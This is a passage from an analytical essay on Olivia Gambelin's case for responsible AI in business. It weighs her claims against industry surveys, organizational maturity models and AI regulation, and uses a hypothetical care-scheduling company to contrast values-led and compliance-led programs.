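BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 respondents that year, and 85% said they were implementing responsible AI, so Gambelin was right that the practice would spread. But by BCG's count, the share of companies with fully mature programs had risen only from 16% to 25%. Even that rise is uncertain, because BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022) had already reported comprehensive programs at 25% of companies. Other organizations also report low maturity. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity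 Survey* gives companies an average score of 2.0 out of 4, and the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* reports that under 1% have fully put responsible AI into practice.

Nearly a third of the programs in the 2025 survey were less than a year old, and another 40% were between one and three years old. A company that starts now will have a policy later than most, but many others are still working out how to apply theirs. BCG sells advice on responsible AI, so it benefits when companies worry that their programs are too shallow, just as Gambelin benefits when they worry about starting late.

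### Pride and a lost sale

After these figures, Gambelin writes that for her there is "really only one reason" to invest, and that the rest are bonuses. The reason is that responsible AI makes people understand what they are building so thoroughly that they can be proud of it. She says clients always tell her this at some point, and some have told her that they "get to fall in love with the technology again". On Pondering AI, she compares this reaction to staying up until three in the morning in deep conversation with someone you had only known casually.

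This could plausibly happen at Tarnside. An engineer who has spent months making the scheduler faster might meet a carer for the first time and learn how a run of bad weekends affects her family. The engineer would understand the product better and might enjoy the work more. But Gambelin goes further, calling responsible AI the only way to build something to be proud of "without fail". Her evidence is what her own consulting clients have told her. People can also be proud of a product that harms others, especially if they never meet the people it harms.

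Pride may still persuade a leader who isn't persuaded by a 1.3% return. For leaders who care mainly about sales, Gambelin has a story, which she told Nevala, about a company choosing a software vendor. The company had found one that met all its needs, and near the end of the process it asked for the vendor's responsible AI policy. The vendor refused to share it, calling it proprietary. The company wondered what the vendor was hiding and chose a competitor.

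Gambelin had heard the story secondhand, and she named neither company. Many buyers might never have asked, since Accenture found that only 43% of companies acquiring AI models had procurement measures such as regulatory checks or outside audits. But this vendor lost the sale at once, not three years later, and it could have avoided that objection by sending a document it said it already had.

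## From scattered efforts to routine practice, and the contrast with compliance

The vendor that lost the sale said it had a responsible AI policy, but its engineers may not have followed it. The third part of Gambelin's book is largely about turning policies into habits. It opens with chapter 10, which covers the phases of adoption and how readers can tell which one their company has reached. In interviews, Gambelin talks about maturity more loosely, without naming phases. She describes where companies start, what holds them back and what a mature company can do.

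### How Gambelin describes maturity

Many companies start with good intentions and little else. Byford said that even the best-intentioned people can do AI badly if they haven't thought about everything that goes into a product. Gambelin agreed, saying that such people lack the foundations to act on their intentions.

She described the next difficulty in a more recent interview for BambooHR's *AI Leaders are Replacing Regulatory Guesswork with Stable, Agile Internal Operating Models*. When several teams run their own efforts and nobody is clearly in charge of them all, expectations keep changing and people tire of the friction. Anyone who then tries to combine the efforts seems to be grabbing power. "If everyone's responsible, no one's responsible," she said, which qualifies her earlier point that every department has a role.

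Tarnside could easily get into this state. The product team has a checklist for the scheduler, the support team has its own rules about opening records, and the office manager buys a meeting transcription tool without consulting either team. Each team is trying to be careful, but nobody has asked where the recordings go.

Gambelin would start with a process the company already has, such as purchasing. She warns that many vendors promise things AI cannot do, so someone has to check their claims. If Tarnside makes that check a mandatory step in every purchase, the office manager will go through it without needing to know any ethics. The company can also tighten the check when a law changes, without retraining everyone. She recommends that each team work out what the company's principles mean for its own job, because people are more likely to keep to principles they helped define.

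In her account, a mature company balances the risk and innovation sides of its values. That is a reasonable aim, but a manager would struggle to tell whether the company had achieved it. Gambelin had earlier contributed to a more concrete scale, a guide for startups called the *Ethics Maturity Continuum*, by Bose, Raghavan and colleagues. It has three ratings (below average, average and exemplary) for each of five criteria: accountability, intentional design, fairness, social impact, and trust and transparency. Each rating comes with an action. For example, a young startup that has never checked its training data for bias rates below average on fairness and should document the possible biases within 90 days.

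The standard rises as a company grows. A young startup gets the top rating for accountability, exemplary, if it has a head of product management whose job includes AI governance. Once it reaches its third major round of venture funding (Series C), the same arrangement gets the bottom rating, below average, unless the company also has outside auditors or advisers. This makes sense, since a larger company can usually do more damage and afford more checks. But most of the criteria concern whether a role, report or process exists, and a company can have all of those without treating anyone better.

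### A finer scale from Microsoft

Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) offer a much more detailed scale in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, with 24 dimensions that each have five levels, from "latent" to "leading". They interviewed responsible AI specialists and practitioners, most of them at Microsoft, about the more and less mature practices they had seen. They then refined the results with internal experts, consulting about 90 people in all.

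The dimensions form a pyramid. The base is the organization's foundations, such as leadership, policy and training. The middle is how teams approach the work, including how early they start and whether different specialists work together. The top is the work itself, such as finding, measuring and reducing risks. A team will struggle with this work if its leaders have given it no time or money.

The levels for leadership and culture give a clear account of how scattered efforts become routine:

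- At level 2, the company says it values responsible AI, but a few passionate individuals do whatever work gets done.
- At level 3, passionate teams in a few parts of the company do the work, and managers cite shipping pressures as a reason not to give it priority.
- At level 4, leaders plan long-term funding and reward some teams for the work.
- At level 5, the work is part of business as usual, and the company won't release an AI product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks.

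Descriptions like these can distinguish a dull training course from an excellent one, which the Values Canvas can't do. Vorvoreanu and colleagues put training that is too generic or hard to apply at level 3, and effective training at level 4. Tarnside's yearly data protection course, which never mentions AI, would rank below level 3.

The researchers advise companies against combining the levels into an overall score, because level 5 in tools does not have the same effect as level 5 in leadership. They would rather have leaders and teams both rate the company, then look at where they disagree. If Tarnside's chief technology officer put its leadership at level 4 and its testers put it at level 2, recording a 3 would hide their disagreement, which is the exercise's most useful finding.

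Microsoft had not yet piloted the model when the researchers published it, and the conference version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), still presents the model as an initial step. The levels reflect what experienced people consider mature, and nobody can tell from them whether a company at level 4 harms fewer people than one at level 2.

### What companies have put into practice

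*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies are much better at setting up structures for responsible AI than at using them. In February and March 2024, researchers from Stanford and the consultancy Accenture surveyed top executives at 1,000 organizations worldwide, all with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. They presented the results at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

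They gave each company two scores out of 100. Organizational maturity covers governance, purchasing, training and support from leaders. Operational maturity covers specific safeguards, such as measures to reduce bias or resist attacks. The scores place companies at five levels:

| Level | Organizational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
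| Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of companies reached one of the top two levels for organization, but only 7% did for operations, and none reached the highest level on both. Reuel and colleagues warn that companies may look better prepared than they are, which could give the public a false sense of security. This fits Gambelin's view that intentions and policies achieve little until people can act on them.

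But the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Companies got partial credit for governance they were still developing, but a safeguard counted only if it had been fully introduced. A company that had started on every safeguard and finished none would score zero for operations, while one halfway through setting up its governance would score around 50 for governance.

Another weakness of the operational score is that the researchers asked about safeguards only for risks a company considered relevant. Just 29% of respondents selected fairness, and a company that had never thought about bias would lose no points for ignoring it. The respondents were also all top executives, who may not know what happens in their product teams. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise asking both executives and product teams for this reason.

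Some of the answers support Gambelin's emphasis on people. Nearly a third of companies had too few staff skilled in human-centered design, compared with about a fifth for technical risk or legal skills. But 88% of the executives thought the developers of large generative models, rather than the organizations using them, should deal with the risks of generative AI. Gambelin holds companies accountable for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build, so most of these executives would fall short of her standard.

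Organizations appear to have made slow progress since then. According to State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*, the average maturity score McKinsey reported rose from 2.0 out of 4 in 2025 to 2.3 in its survey of about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. A different mix of companies could account for some of the rise.

None of these surveys tests Gambelin's method, because each measures companies against its own model. Her evidence is still mainly what clients tell her, but her claims have become firmer. The book claims a 28% cut in failures. She later told BambooHR that a cut of "at least 30%" has "been proven", and that 80% to 90% of AI initiatives fail. She gave no source for either new figure, and the survey behind the 28% was not about failed projects. A 30% cut from that failure rate would still leave 56% to 63% of initiatives failing.

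### Starting from the law

A company could instead organize the work around laws and standards. The most important law is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on August 1, 2024. It sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. It bans a few uses and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as many of those for hiring or managing workers. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The rest face few or no new duties.

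The Act applies in stages, and the *AI Governance Handbook* gives deadlines running to 2027. The bans took effect in February 2025, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that had organized its work around August 2026 had to plan without knowing whether that date would change.

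In the United States, many companies use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. A company assigns responsibility for AI risks (govern), works out where it uses AI and whom it could affect (map), tests for problems (measure), and deals with the most serious ones (manage). A company can build a compliance program around the framework, but NIST won't punish it for doing the work badly.

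Gambelin welcomes regulation. She told Byford that the AI Act had created an industry of governance work, and that its influence would reach far beyond Europe because so many companies do business there. She advises clients on when and how to follow the rules, but she says she is "not much of a compliance and policy person" and leaves the compliance work to specialists she works with.

In 2024 Gambelin told AI Data Analytics Network that some companies had made a mistake by putting off responsible AI until the EU AI Act set out what they had to do. She considers compliance a small part of responsible AI. By the time she spoke to BambooHR, European regulators were signaling that they would scale the Act back, and the US government was threatening, through an executive order, to withhold money from states with AI laws it considered too burdensome. She argued that a company with clear principles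 and processes can treat compliance as "something you layer on" and doesn't have to rebuild its operations whenever a regulator changes course.

This extends the book's position, and the Act's shifting dates support it. But she goes too far in suggesting that such a company is ready to comply with any new regulation. A law may demand particular records, tests and registrations that a company wouldn't think to produce just because it cares about fairness. Good foundations make that work easier, but someone still has to read the law and do what it requires.

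Reuel and colleagues found that companies facing more regulation scored lower on both kinds of maturity. These companies may simply have riskier systems to manage, so the finding doesn't show that regulation holds them back. Healthcare companies scored well, and the researchers think regulatory demands are probably part of the reason.

### One scheduler, two programs

Suppose Tarnside sells its scheduler to agencies in Ireland, where the AI Act applies. Its engineers discover that the software fills gaps faster if it learns which carers usually accept visits at short notice and asks them first. Agencies would welcome this feature, but a carer who rarely says no could end up with most of the disrupted evenings.

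In a compliance-led program, the head of compliance would begin by asking which rules apply. The Act treats software that allocates work according to people's behavior as high-risk, so Tarnside would probably have to document how the feature works, keep logs, assess the risks and make sure a manager at the agency could overrule it. The head of compliance would also check the laws on discrimination and working hours. If the records were complete and the tests showed no problem, the program would have succeeded. But a carer can lose four evenings a week to short-notice visits without anyone breaking those laws.

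Under Gambelin's approach, the chief technology officer would ask what the company's definition of fairness requires. Tarnside had already said that carers should get a fair share of good shifts, so the team would talk to some carers. It might learn that some accept short-notice visits because they want the extra pay, while others accept them because they are afraid of losing hours. It could then let each carer set a limit on these visits.

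| | Gambelin's approach | Compliance-led program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What does fairness require here? | Which laws and standards apply? |
| Owner | Chief technology officer | Head of compliance |
| Measure of success | Carers share the disruption fairly and the product does well | Records and tests meet the requirements |
| Where no rule applies | The team decides from its definition of fairness | The feature can go ahead unless someone objects on other grounds |

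The comparison is a little unfair to compliance. A good compliance officer might well ask about those four evenings, and anyone using the NIST framework would have to consider whom the feature affects. The values-led team could also make a serious mistake, such as forgetting to keep logs. Tarnside then could not explain to a carer why the software had stopped offering her work, however carefully the team had defined fairness.

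Compliance also gives a company a more definite measure of success. Gambelin told AI Data Analytics Network that each client has its own success story. For one it was employees feeling confident in their work, for another saving time on governance, and for a third catching a fault in the data that might have led to a lawsuit. Those are all real benefits, but a company that chooses its own measure can choose one on which it already does well, whereas an outside auditor holds it to a fixed list of requirements.

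### When fairness loses the contract

The limit on short-notice visits makes the scheduler slower to fill gaps. Suppose a competitor offers the same feature without a limit, and two agencies tell Tarnside they are thinking of switching.

On Pondering AI, Gambelin said she loves watching clients realize they don't have to choose between their values and success. That is often true, and Tarnside's effort to send clients a familiar carer could both please families and win business. But with the short-notice feature, the company does have to choose between the two, at least for now.

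Gambelin told Byford that people eventually tire of manipulative products. Her example was Facebook, which she said was designed to keep people on the screen and is no longer used by anyone in the youngest generations. The example is weak because Facebook's owner, Meta, reported more than three billion monthly users at the end of 2023 and also owns Instagram, where many of those younger people went. Facebook users can also leave when they get tired of it, but a carer can't stop using the scheduler without leaving her job, and the agency that chose the software benefits from the evenings she gives up.

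Vorvoreanu and colleagues treat this kind of conflict as a normal part of the work. In their model, a company that identifies a problem and puts off fixing it is less mature than one that delays the product, and sometimes the most mature decision is not to build the system at all. But few employees have a reason to argue for that. One practitioner quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." A values-led program can become a box-ticking exercise too. The article describes companies that publish policies and declare values but never follow through because nobody is clearly responsible for doing so.

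The three years that Gambelin allows for a business impact make this harder, because a company about to lose two customers needs quick results.

A legal limit on short-notice visits would solve Tarnside's problem, because its competitor would have to obey it too. Regulators can also punish a company for ignoring the law, but enforcing its own values is mainly up to the company. This is the strongest argument for compliance, and it applies to far more companies than the bad actors Gambelin leaves to regulators. Most companies that drop a safeguard under pressure probably mean no harm and would have kept it if their competitors had to do the same.

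Her division of labor therefore depends on regulators doing their part. Yet she told BambooHR that companies should stop waiting for regulators because the rules are so unstable. That is good advice for willing companies, but if governments weaken their laws, nobody is left to restrain the unwilling ones, which can then undercut companies like Tarnside.

Customers could do some of the regulators' work. Gambelin told Byford that as companies adopt responsible AI, they will demand better technology from their vendors, and the vendor that refused to share its policy has already faced such demands. This pressure works best when a bad product harms the buyer. The agencies buying Tarnside's scheduler gain from unlimited short-notice visits, so they are unlikely to demand a limit. A public health service that pays for the care might demand one if it found that exhausted carers were leaving and elderly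 clients kept being sent carers they didn't know.
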